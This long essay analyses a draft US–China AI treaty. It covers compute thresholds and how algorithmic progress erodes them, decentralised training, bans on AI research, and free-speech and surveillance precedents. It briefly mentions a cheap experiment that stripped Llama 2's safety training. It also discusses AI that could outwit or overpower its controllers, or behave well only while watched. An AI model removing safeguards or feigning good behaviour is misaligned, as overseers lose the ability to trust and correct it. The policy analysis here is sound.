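Rivalry between governments protects private data much less when a government inspects data centres at home. No foreign rival insists on secrecy, and a company may be satisfied once its own model is safe. Washington and Beijing could each hide their laboratories' secrets from the other while reading whatever they liked about their own citizens. Hospital patients would benefit if the encryption protecting the model also happened to cover their records, but they take no part in the negotiations and might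 not even know that an inspection took place. Courts may limit what American officials can read, though the case law is unsettled. Sastry and colleagues recommend that the statute itself limit what information a regulator may request. That would protect patients more dependably than rivalry between two governments, as long as the legislature passes it before the equipment is in place.

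## Why limits on computing tighten as training gets cheaper

Even a law that strictly limits what inspectors may see has to say which computing jobs they may check. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sorts training runs by size, measured in FLOP. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it started. Above 10²⁴, training would be illegal, with exceptions for work such as medical technology. People could keep using larger models that already existed, of which there were 50 to 100 in mid-2025, but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

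The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they consider dangerous because they expect each FLOP to achieve more as training methods improve. Each improvement reduces that safety margin.

### How a fixed limit wears away

Suppose that better methods divide the compute needed for a given ability by *f* each year. An ability that takes *C* FLOP today will then take, after *n* years,

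*C* / *f*ⁿ

At 40% of their peak speed, the 16 H100s that the draft would leave unmonitored would take about 18 days to perform 10²² FLOP and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% of peak speed and lower-precision arithmetic, which the H100 does twice as fast. Either way, a forbidden training run on private chips would be too slow for most people to bother with.

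After five years of progress at *f* = 3, training a model to the ability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need only about 4×10²¹, and the same 16 chips would finish in about a week. At *f* = 6, they would finish in less than six hours. Both runs would fall below 10²² FLOP, so they would be legal and exempt from reporting.

| *f* | Time on 16 H100s after one year | After two years | After five years | Years until the run needs only 10²² FLOP |
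|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 months | 7 months | 1 week | 4.2 |
| 6 | 10 months | 7 weeks | Under 6 hours | 2.6 |
| 16 | 16 weeks | 1 week | 2.5 minutes | 1.7 |
| 60 | 1 month | 12 hours | Under a second | 1.1 |

The five-year figures in the two lower rows are implausible, because they would mean training such a model in under a second. Rates this high can't last long, but they can matter even if they are brief, because the last column is under two years for both rows.

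A government that wanted to keep the same ability out of private hands would have to divide its limits by *f* every year. At *f* = 3, a cap of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about 5 after one year, 2 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four, which is one gaming computer with an RTX 4090. At *f* = 6, the cap would reach that level in about two and a half years. A hobbyist with a few second-hand chips who was far below the limit when the law passed would end up above it without having bought anything.

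The draft treaty allows for such reductions and says the cap might have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents. It also lets the head of the treaty's technical body change the thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. A cluster that was legal one day could therefore be illegal the next, which is hard to reconcile with due process unless the rules give its owner time to comply.

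Lowering the limits also denies honest users a benefit of better training methods. The hospital group's three-week run on 32 chips takes about 1.7×10²² FLOP, so it needs approval. A year later, at *f* = 3, training an equally good sepsis model would take about 6×10²¹ FLOP, but it would be exempt from approval only if the threshold had not been lowered.

### How fast training methods improve

The draft's figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The study starts from a formula that predicts a language model's error *L*:

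*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, *E* is the error that would remain however large *N* and *D* became, and the other letters are constants. The researchers then treated *N* and *D* as growing every year, so a newer model counts as larger than an older one with the same number of parameters. The growth that best fits the models' actual errors shows how much compute the better methods saved. The study's data run from 2012 to 2023 and mostly concern pre-training, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large general collection of data.

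Other estimates seem to confirm this one, though they don't all measure the same thing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, lists three that all come to about 3 or 4 a year. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and another comes from the prices people pay to use models.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many different tests of AI ability on one scale and estimated faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier work. They modelled a model's ability as

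ability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the methods. Imagine two models trained with the same compute a year apart, of which the newer scores higher by some amount *Δ*. The older methods would have needed *e*^(*Δ*/*k*) times as much compute to match it, and that number is *f*. This makes the result very sensitive to *k*. If one value of *k* gives *f* = 6, half that value gives *f* = 36. And the main estimate of *k* rested on only 12 models, all from three generations of Meta's Llama.

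The highest estimate comes from the institute that drafted the treaty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures catch-up, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an ability falls once some model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on a widely used index of AI ability, the author found the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models to see how fast the lowest compute needed fell. The median rate of decline across the scores was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average gave about 60.

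The rates behind these two numbers vary widely. The record fell by a factor of about 2 a year at one score and almost 30,000 a year at another. A similar calculation by Ho and colleagues gave a median of about 10, with a range from 2 to 400, but they thought it too unreliable for the main part of their paper.

A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* objected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, distorted the result because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The author left both out and still got 16 and 44. The commenter withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests. The author's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2 and 200.

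Much of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from what each estimate counts. The catch-up figure includes later stages of training, which the older study mostly left out. It also counts two kinds of saving that may not be improvements in training at all:

- Small models can learn from the output of larger ones. Somebody still had to pay for the larger model, but its compute doesn't appear in the small model's total.
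- Recent models often work through a problem at length before answering, which moves some of the cost from training to inference. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model, beat a predecessor that was less than eight months older with about a tenth of the training compute, but it cost more to run because its answers were so much longer.

Catch-up matters when estimating what a person could soon do with 16 chips, because that person is free to copy larger models too. But a working treaty would prevent new large models, and small models would eventually learn all they could from the existing ones. So I would not expect a factor of 16 or more to last long under such a treaty, although it could weaken the limits a lot in the first year or two.

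*The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, concludes that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It warns that changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than cleverer algorithms.

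Training efficiency can also improve in sudden jumps, which an average hides. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7 on its own. Another invention of that size would cut the training time on 16 H100s from five years to about eight months, and the authority might not learn of it until somebody published it.

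### Training over ordinary internet connections

A cap on private clusters assumes that training a large model requires many chips in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two ways around this. A large company can link several of its own data centres, which remain easy to find, or strangers can pool their chips over the internet.

Pooling chips is difficult because they have to keep exchanging updates to the model during training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take 5,000 years to train if ordinary home connections had to carry all that traffic. DiLoCo reduces the traffic by letting each participant train alone for up to 500 steps before sharing results, but training then takes more compute. Eight participants need about 1.5 times as much as one, and by a simple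 extrapolation 10,000 would need about six times as much as one.

By 2026 such projects had produced working, moderate-sized models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained by volunteers who didn't need anyone's approval to take part. Its developers report results close to those of similar models trained in ordinary data centres, though they admit that the comparison isn't fully controlled. In *Agora* (2026), the company Pluralis Research reports that 330 contributors, mostly using consumer graphics chips, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens (pieces of words) in 40 days. Each contributor held only one part of the model.

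A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For the Pluralis model, this gives

6 × 8.6×10⁹ × 5×10¹¹ ≈ 2.6×10²² FLOP

That is above the threshold where the draft treaty would require approval. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. So a student who lent her gaming computer to a project like this could become part of an illegal cluster, even though her own chip is far below the limit.

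The regime is probably still enforceable for the most powerful models, at least for now. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes a researcher, Erdil, who considers it almost impossible to train a leading model on a network of ordinary computers. Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology, but it found at the end of 2025 that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousand times less compute than the leading models. The internet projects were growing 20-fold a year, against fivefold for the leading companies, and would need more than five years to catch up even if both rates continued.

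The draft's limits are far below the frontier, however, so they are already within reach. The largest active network that Epoch AI found performed about 9×10¹⁷ useful FLOP per second. At that speed it would reach the draft's absolute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days. At its peak, Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, could have performed 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

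An open project has to advertise for participants, so police could find its website as easily as volunteers can. A secret network of people who trusted each other would be harder to discover, but smaller.

### Three ways to respond

A legislature that has set a limit in FLOP can let the limit lose its effect as training methods improve, extend monitoring to consumer machines, or restrict research that makes training cheaper.

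Letting a limit on computing lapse restricts freedom the least. The United States did this with supercomputers when ordinary machines overtook its thresholds. A limit may also lapse without anyone deciding that it should. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that the AI bill California's governor vetoed in 2024 would probably not have covered OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, even though it was meant to regulate the next generation of leading models. A temporary limit can still be worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time well, for instance to work out how to make powerful models safe, but Scher and colleagues think that work may take decades.

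Extending the monitoring would apply a rule for data centres to home computers, although the methods for checking computations already work poorly on a hospital's 32 chips. Scher and colleagues concede that if the trend continues, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous". They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and write that doing so is "certainly not morally desirable".

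They therefore choose the third option, which they call unfortunate. PauseAI (2024), which campaigns to stop the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, reasons similarly. It expects that somebody may one day be able to train a superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, and it suggests limiting improvements to chips and the publication of new training methods. Both proposals would restrict researchers partly to avoid surveillance of everybody else.

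The draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. For an ability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to still take more than 10²² after 30 years, a research ban would have to keep *f* below 100^(1/30), or about 1.17. Methods could then improve by no more than about 17% a year, but the lowest of the estimates above is about 200%. If better data explain most of the progress, the ban would also have to cover the people who select and write training data, many of whom wouldn't think of themselves as AI researchers.

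### Whether a cap would slow progress by itself

A ban on research may be unnecessary, because a cap on training would slow research anyway. A commenter in *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most of the clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had not become cheaper. Researchers learn what works by trial and error, and when compute is scarce they waste time on small tricks that turn out not to matter. If this is right, we can't apply a value of *f* from a period of explosive growth in computing to a world that has stopped that growth.

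This objection seems partly right to me, and it could matter a great deal. If a cap reduced *f* from 3 to 1.5, the compute needed for an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would fall to the 10²² threshold after 11 years instead of four. But we have little direct evidence of how far *f* would fall, since nobody has capped AI training worldwide. The draft would also let researchers run as many experiments below 10²² FLOP as they liked and use existing large models to produce better training data. Another participant in the same discussion agreed that more expensive hardware would have prevented some experiments, but still thought that limits on hardware would eventually fail.

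Another objection is that the formula measures how quickly a fixed ability becomes cheap, but the danger comes from whoever has the most capable models. An ability that is alarming today may be harmless in five years, when banks and hospitals defend themselves with much better models. On this view, a government could keep watching the few largest data centres and leave everyone else free to catch up to older models.

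The argument that better models can protect against worse ones is fairly convincing for computer attacks, since a better model can help find and repair weaknesses before a worse one exploits them. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because a vaccine takes time to make and distribute even if a model designs it in an afternoon. The argument also depends on the leading models continuing to improve, which the draft treaty would prevent. And it does not hold for a system that could overpower everyone, if such a system is possible, because that system would be just as dangerous when a hobbyist could afford it.

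The objection supports a higher limit. Suppose that the really dangerous abilities start at a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, a thousand times above the draft's ban. Sixteen H100s perform about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year, so a year of training on them could not produce those abilities until almost eight years from now at *f* = 3, or almost five at *f* = 6. Until then a government could leave small clusters alone. But each further tenfold increase in the danger threshold adds only about two years at *f* = 3, or about 15 months at *f* = 6.

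## Bans on AI research and the freedom to inquire and publish

If better training methods keep forcing a government to lower its limits on computing power, it can try to stop research into those methods. Scher and colleagues propose this in their draft treaty, partly to avoid having to monitor home computers. But monitoring chips was attractive partly because it let officials leave researchers alone, and a research ban gives up much of that advantage.

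### What the draft forbids and who decides

The draft restricts research that advances AI capabilities or performance, and research that makes the rest of the treaty harder to verify. The commentary applies the restriction to anything that might make models more capable or more efficient to train, which includes a lot of ordinary computer science. The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" covers model design, training algorithms, ways of dividing work among chips, and the selection of training data. It excludes prompting, which means writing better instructions for a finished model.

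Hardware engineers would face limits on research that could make the rules harder to verify. They could not look for ways to make AI chips outside the monitored factories. They could not design more efficient AI chips either, because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. Scher and colleagues would also consider restricting research on consumer hardware that is good at training AI.

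A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would decide which research is restricted, much as an American agency decides which nuclear information is secret. The head of the technical body could change the restrictions immediately for security reasons, with the same 30-day limit as for the computing thresholds. An author whose paper spends six months in peer review might therefore find that the rules had changed before it was published.

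The exceptions mostly concern training runs. The technical body could allow larger runs for safety evaluations, self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that its head considers safe, though the United States or China could veto this. So a hospital might get permission to train a large model that finds tumours. But its engineers might not be allowed to invent a better way to train it, since the method would probably improve other models too and would not be on the list of approved techniques.

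Each country would set its own penalties, which should be proportionate but severe enough to deter. For the most serious cases, the commentary suggests the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a template. That law allowed the death penalty for people who disclosed nuclear secrets with treasonous intent.

### Three researchers under the definition

Suppose a mathematician discovers a better optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and proves that it reduces the compute needed by 20%. Optimizers are on the draft's list, so the ban is meant to stop papers like hers, apparently even if she did all the work with a pencil. The freedom to train below 10²² FLOP without permission wouldn't help her, because it covers training runs, not the discovery of new methods.

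An interpretability researcher, who studies what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. Scher and colleagues want this work to continue, since one of their conditions for lifting the treaty is a field of safety research with years of success. But suppose she finds that a third of the model's internal connections do nothing useful, and that the model runs faster without them. She has now improved its performance. The draft would have national agencies set up a secure channel for reporting such accidental discoveries, so she would probably have to report the finding and leave it out of her paper.

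This overlap has already occurred. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Within the year, other researchers used tests based on that discovery to design H3, a model architecture meant to process long texts more efficiently.

The third case is a student who repeats a published experiment on a single H100. At 40% of its peak speed, the chip performs about 10²¹ FLOP in a month, a tenth of the amount that would require approval. She adds no new method, so her work looks lawful under the draft. She could also repeat the $200 experiment that removed the safety training from Llama 2. The draft is more lenient here than the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop her from modifying any covered model during its pause.

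But a replication usually goes beyond repeating the original work. If the student tries five settings to find out why her results differ, and one of them learns faster, she is doing the same thing as the mathematician on a smaller scale. Confirming which published tricks work also helps anyone trying to train a better model. The definition is clear about the optimizer, but the student and the mathematician would have to ask an official.

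### Interviews, whereabouts and informants

Each national agency would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields so that the researchers knew which research was restricted. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work close to it. The officials could also monitor where these people work and live, and place auditors inside organisations such as former AI laboratories.

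Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because so few people have the skills. The conference version by Scher and colleagues puts the number at "likely only thousands or tens of thousands". The fuller draft gives estimates for several groups:

| Group | Estimated number of people |
|---|---|
| Those crucial to building leading models | Hundreds |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 |
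| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million |
| People with at least basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions |

The figure of 5,000 is a rough estimate. Six AI developers had credited a total of 2,708 contributors in announcements and reports on their models, and Scher and colleagues roughly doubled that number to account for companies that don't publish such lists.

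These numbers make it plausible to watch the people who could build today's leading models, but less plausible to watch everyone who might try a different approach. Scher and colleagues concede that developing another kind of machine intelligence might take only a few researchers and ordinary computers. Those researchers could be among the millions of people in the last row of the table, and no agency can interview that many.

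Monitoring the whereabouts of people who have committed no crime would burden them heavily. The commentary cites as a precedent the International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. But the centre offered work and contact with foreign colleagues, so it is better evidence for paying researchers than for monitoring them. Unemployed AI researchers might well accept a salary for other work.

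An American could refuse to answer interview questions that might incriminate her, so the interviews would be least effective with people who had something to hide. Even researchers who had done nothing wrong might worry about disclosing their unpublished ideas. The draft requires the technical body to keep sensitive information confidential in its reports on researchers, but another article requires it to pass all relevant information, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese verification efforts. A researcher in Lyon who described her work to an interviewer would have to assume that two foreign intelligence services could read what she said.

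The draft's generous whistleblower protections cover employees, suppliers and researchers who report violations in good faith, as well as relatives put at risk by the report. Employers could not punish them or hold them to confidentiality agreements, and governments would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues also considered rewards, but worried that these would look like paying citizens to betray their countries. The whistleblower article has no similar protection for a researcher whom a colleague wrongly accuses in good faith.

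A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials could search anyone who left the site in the meantime. But the treaty's governing council would have to approve the inspection unanimously, and its first members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection on its own territory, so researchers in the two countries that matter most might be the hardest to check.

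### Prior restraint and the hydrogen bomb

Stopping a publication in advance, rather than punishing it afterwards, is called prior restraint. American courts treat it as the least tolerable limit on free speech, but they have left a narrow exception. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart thought publication might well harm the country, but he was not convinced that the harm would be direct, immediate and irreparable.

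Under a separate rule for nuclear weapons, dating from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about how to design or make them is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this "born secret". In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to an article by the physicist Hans Bethe, and *Scientific American* changed the text and burned 3,000 printed copies.

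In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, fought in court to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb is built. The journalist Howard Morland had worked this out from public sources, and the magazine wanted to show that the secrecy was pointless. The federal judge in the case, Warren (1979), recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that he issued a temporary order on 9 March against disclosing any restricted data in the article. He replaced it with a preliminary injunction on 28 March. Morland and the editors had refused security clearances because these would have limited what they could write. As a result, they were absent from the secret hearing, and their lawyers could not tell them what happened there.

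The ban lasted less than seven months. Other publications printed similar information, and the government gave up. The Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October, according to its *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). The magazine published the article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, which describes the case as one of the few in American history in which a court has stopped a periodical from publishing.

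A government that wanted to ban AI papers could borrow Warren's main argument. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe an important right, but wrongly letting it publish might result in nuclear war. Anyone who believes that AI could kill everyone can say the same about a paper on training methods. Congress could also strengthen the government's case by passing a statute that authorizes injunctions against such papers. The Atomic Energy Act expressly allowed the government to seek an injunction against the magazine, whereas no statute had clearly done so in the Pentagon Papers case.

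The precedent is weak, though, because it is one trial judge's preliminary decision and no higher court reviewed it. More importantly, most AI papers, such as one describing an optimizer that saves 20% of compute, would not meet his test of direct and immediate harm. The danger that Scher and colleagues describe comes from thousands of such improvements added together, so a test applied to one publication at a time would allow nearly all of them. A design that cut the compute needed a hundredfold might meet the test if the government could prove what it would lead to.

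Bombs and AI also differ in a practical way. Morland's article did not let its readers build a hydrogen bomb, because they would still have needed plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments could therefore tolerate losing control of some of the knowledge as long as they controlled the material. In AI, better knowledge reduces the amount of computing power that people need. This is a reason to think that secrecy would matter more for AI than it did for bombs, and that each leak would do more damage.

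US law treats experiments differently from papers. The Supreme Court has never recognised a general right to do scientific research, and a legislature can forbid a dangerous experiment as it can forbid other dangerous conduct. A ban on running certain training experiments would therefore be more likely to survive in court than a ban on writing about them. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might start by restricting funding and publication. In the United States, restricting federal grants would be legally easy, but restricting publication would be much harder.

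### When source code counts as speech

Encryption is a closer precedent than the bomb, because it too is software that someone can write at home. The State Department controlled the export of many encryption programs as munitions until 1996, when the Commerce Department took over the licensing. Publishing a program on the internet could count as exporting it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions. Officials have issued hundreds of these secrecy orders on patent applications related to cryptography.

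In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), an appeals court held by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision, and did not allow an applicant to challenge a refusal in court. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

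Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, had a similar dispute over programs he wanted to put on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may have more room to regulate what code does than what it expresses. It sent the case back to a lower court. *Junger* is the sounder precedent, since the *Bernstein* opinion no longer stands.

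Both cases apply quite well to AI, where researchers commonly publish code with their papers. A court that followed *Junger* would treat the mathematician's optimizer as speech even if she released only the program. It might still uphold a ban if the government showed that the ban targeted the program's function and went no further than necessary. The *Bernstein* opinion also suggests that such a law should include clear standards, a deadline and an appeal to a judge. Under the draft treaty, only governments can start the dispute process, so national law would have to give researchers that appeal.

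Strong encryption spread around the world while these controls were in force. The controls may have delayed its use in ordinary products for years, but they did no more than that, and people who wanted strong encryption badly enough could get it.

### Pauses that scientists accepted

Biologists have twice stopped dangerous work with little police enforcement. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They worried about experiments that might, for instance, give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from viruses that cause tumours. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. Seven months later, in February 1975, about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with safety precautions that depended on the risk. The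 American government issued formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them when the feared accidents did not happen.

The other case concerns virus research. In 2011, two laboratories altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. A US advisory board first recommended that the laboratories leave key details out of their papers, then changed its mind, and both papers came out in 2012. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of experiment for about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more contagious, and the halt lasted until December 2017. President Trump ordered another suspension in May 2025.

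These pauses show that scientists will give up promising experiments when they believe in the danger. They also show that a restriction can shrink, though critics often assume it can only grow. But the conditions were much easier than they would be for AI. The biologists could describe the forbidden experiments in a few sentences and leave the rest of their field alone, and they expected to resume the work soon in safer laboratories. Scher and colleagues foresee a halt that may last decades, and they know of no safe laboratory for a system that could outwit the people controlling it.

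Another difference is who pays for the research. The virus pause worked largely through federal grants, which nobody has a constitutional right to receive. Private companies fund most of the leading AI research, so a similar measure would affect universities but have little effect on the companies. In 1974 there was also no large industry waiting for the results of gene splicing, though one developed soon afterwards.

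### Lawful research that people might give up

A ban can discourage lawful work as well as the work it forbids. Nuclear physicists warned of this in September 1945, when wartime controls still restricted their research. Samuel Allison told reporters that if the government did not lift the controls, nuclear scientists might turn to studying the colour of butterfly wings. Enrico Fermi thought the United States would lose its scientific lead unless research was free. Both men were campaigning against the controls, so their warnings are weak evidence of what physicists would have done.

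The scientific societies that closed some of their sessions to foreigners in the 1980s are better evidence of caution, because they changed what they did even though the work was unclassified. But we can't tell from a few societies how common such caution is or how much useful research it prevents.

AI researchers under the draft treaty would face stronger pressure than those societies did, including interviews with foreign officials and possibly prison, so it seems reasonable to expect many of them to be cautious. Some of that caution would be intended, since Scher and colleagues hope that most researchers will avoid forbidden work because they want to obey the law and keep their jobs. But people like the interpretability researcher might also give up lawful research that is useful for safety and choose subjects further from what the treaty forbids.

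### Whether the ban is necessary and can stay narrow

Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but defend it as a regrettable consequence of the goal. AI improves through better methods as well as more computing, so limits on computing alone would become less effective over time. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little computing that tracking chips would no longer help.

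This argument is sound if the goal is to prevent superintelligence for decades, but much weaker if the goal is only to gain a few years to prepare. Someone with the shorter goal could accept limits on chips and training runs and expect them to hold for a while, even as methods improve. So the need for a research ban depends largely on how hard it is to make powerful AI safe, and experts disagree widely about that.

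In an essay for a 2023 debate about pausing AI, which *Pause For Thought* summarises, the AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that a ban would make the safety problem harder to solve. She says researchers learn to control AI by testing their ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, and a pause would confine them to old models. Before large language models existed, she says, safety research consisted mainly of theory and toy experiments, and much of it turned out to be useless or misleading. She also considers safety and capability almost inseparable. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for instance, made them both better behaved and more useful. She expects that if officials had to approve every safety project in case it also improved performance, they would slow the field as drug regulators slow medicine.

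Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that the early theory had got some important things right. Others doubted that polite behaviour in current models is evidence of success, because a model with different goals could still behave well while people had power over it. Belrose was also writing when GPT-4 was the leading model. The draft treaty would let people keep studying today's much stronger models, and retrain them within limits, so safety researchers would have better models to work with than she feared.

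Her point about approval still applies to the draft, and the interpretability case shows why. In reply to her larger argument, Scher and colleagues think the decisive test comes when an AI is first able to overpower people, and that nobody can learn from failure then. If so, even a great deal of experience with weaker models may not be enough. But distrust of what experiments teach hardly justifies running fewer of them.

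Belrose also predicted that illegal laboratories would appear and that the least careful researchers would move to countries without a pause. Those predictions assume that some countries do not join the pause. A treaty that the United States and China enforced worldwide would leave researchers fewer places to move, although it would not stop a government that had signed from running a secret laboratory.

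Another group of critics doubts that the ban could stay narrow. Scher and colleagues hope the ban will do little damage outside AI "even if it must be somewhat broad within AI". But their draft already extends to chip design, and they expect to add other approaches to AI if these look promising. Much of the mathematics behind training is also used in statistics, engineering and physics. An official deciding whether a new optimisation method is "AI research" will have a good reason to say yes, because she will be blamed if it later helps someone build a dangerous model but not if a physicist has to manage without it.

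A ban that kept spreading might also lose its support. According to *Pause For Thought*, people who dislike AI will stop backing a ban once it interferes with their laptops. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed to the opposite danger, that temporary bans sometimes become permanent. There are examples of both. The pause on recombinant DNA ended within a year, but the rule on nuclear secrets has been in place for eighty years.

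The ban also comes too late for everything already public. The transformer has been in the open literature since 2017, and anyone can download the code for training one. Scher and colleagues accept that they cannot recall models whose weights are public, and they aim the ban at discoveries that nobody has made yet. But old papers may contain good ideas that no one has tried on a large model, and somebody could still find them. Morland did something similar with the bomb by combining individually harmless facts. A student who read a few hundred old papers and worked out which methods combine best would have used only public knowledge, but her result could still be restricted research.

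## Whether the safety gained justifies the surveillance

A regime that tracks chips, inspects computations and can even restrict what a student concludes from old papers needs a strong justification. Its supporters say it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe that could kill everybody. Critics reply that the regime could itself cause a catastrophe by creating a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

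### Bostrom's argument and his warning

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that would almost certainly destroy civilisation unless governments became far better at policing individuals and cooperating with each other. Nobody has drawn one yet, but such a technology could not be uninvented. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

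He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a bomb, whatever the punishment. Among eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. Censorship would only delay them, since somebody else could rediscover the method. Governments would have to catch each of them before the attack, which means watching everybody.

Bostrom imagines a system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings in real time and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could question the wearer or send the police. If it cost $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of global income. But the system would take years to build, and a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, might leave only hours or days to react. Bostrom therefore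 considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby.

He also warns that despots could use the system to prevent rebellions, and that people who knew everything was on record might stop saying anything unusual. If the wrong ideology took hold in a world government, political progress might end for good. He calls a surveillance system on standby "turnkey totalitarianism". He partly answers these concerns by arguing that a system designed calmly, with safeguards, might prevent governments from building a worse one in a panic. He gives no overall verdict, and says that the strength of his argument depends on how likely a black ball is.

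Bostrom's argument has different implications for AI depending on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. His AI example is a race between a few developers, each of whom may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and letting a less careful rival win. An agreement among a few governments and companies could stop that race, with inspectors at the largest data centres. But if better methods let a hobbyist train the same system, the danger would resemble that of the homemade bomb, and governments would have to police homes. His reasoning therefore supports fairly limited monitoring now and, if training becomes that easy, something much closer to the freedom tag.

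### Why a lasting tyranny is possible

The worst totalitarian governments of the twentieth century did not last long. The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether this was luck (Econlib, 2005). Hitler lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became milder after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan thinks succession is the weak point of such regimes. A regime needs loyal successors, but it also has to let them learn from freer countries, or it falls behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative.

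In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. He warned that exaggerated fears of doomsday could provide the excuse for it. He also admitted that his number was a guess, and wrote that anyone it frightened was taking him too seriously.

A treaty on AI chips would be far more limited than a world government. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory, and they would remain rivals in most other respects. Caplan's argument applies better to the research ban, because every member would have to forbid the same work. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* observes that people under a world government could not escape bad policies by moving abroad. A mathematician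 with a forbidden optimizer would have the same problem, even if her country was otherwise free.

Matthew Barnett warned in the 2023 pause debate that temporary bans can become permanent, and he also considered what a permanent ban would require. He expected human-level AI might eventually take only about 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which cost roughly $1 million at the time. The price of computing has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if governments made chips ten times as expensive, falling prices would cancel the increase in about a decade. Better training methods would lower the cost further, and an international police force would have to suppress what we ordinarily consider free speech to stop them. Barnett concluded, with some uncertainty, that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state.

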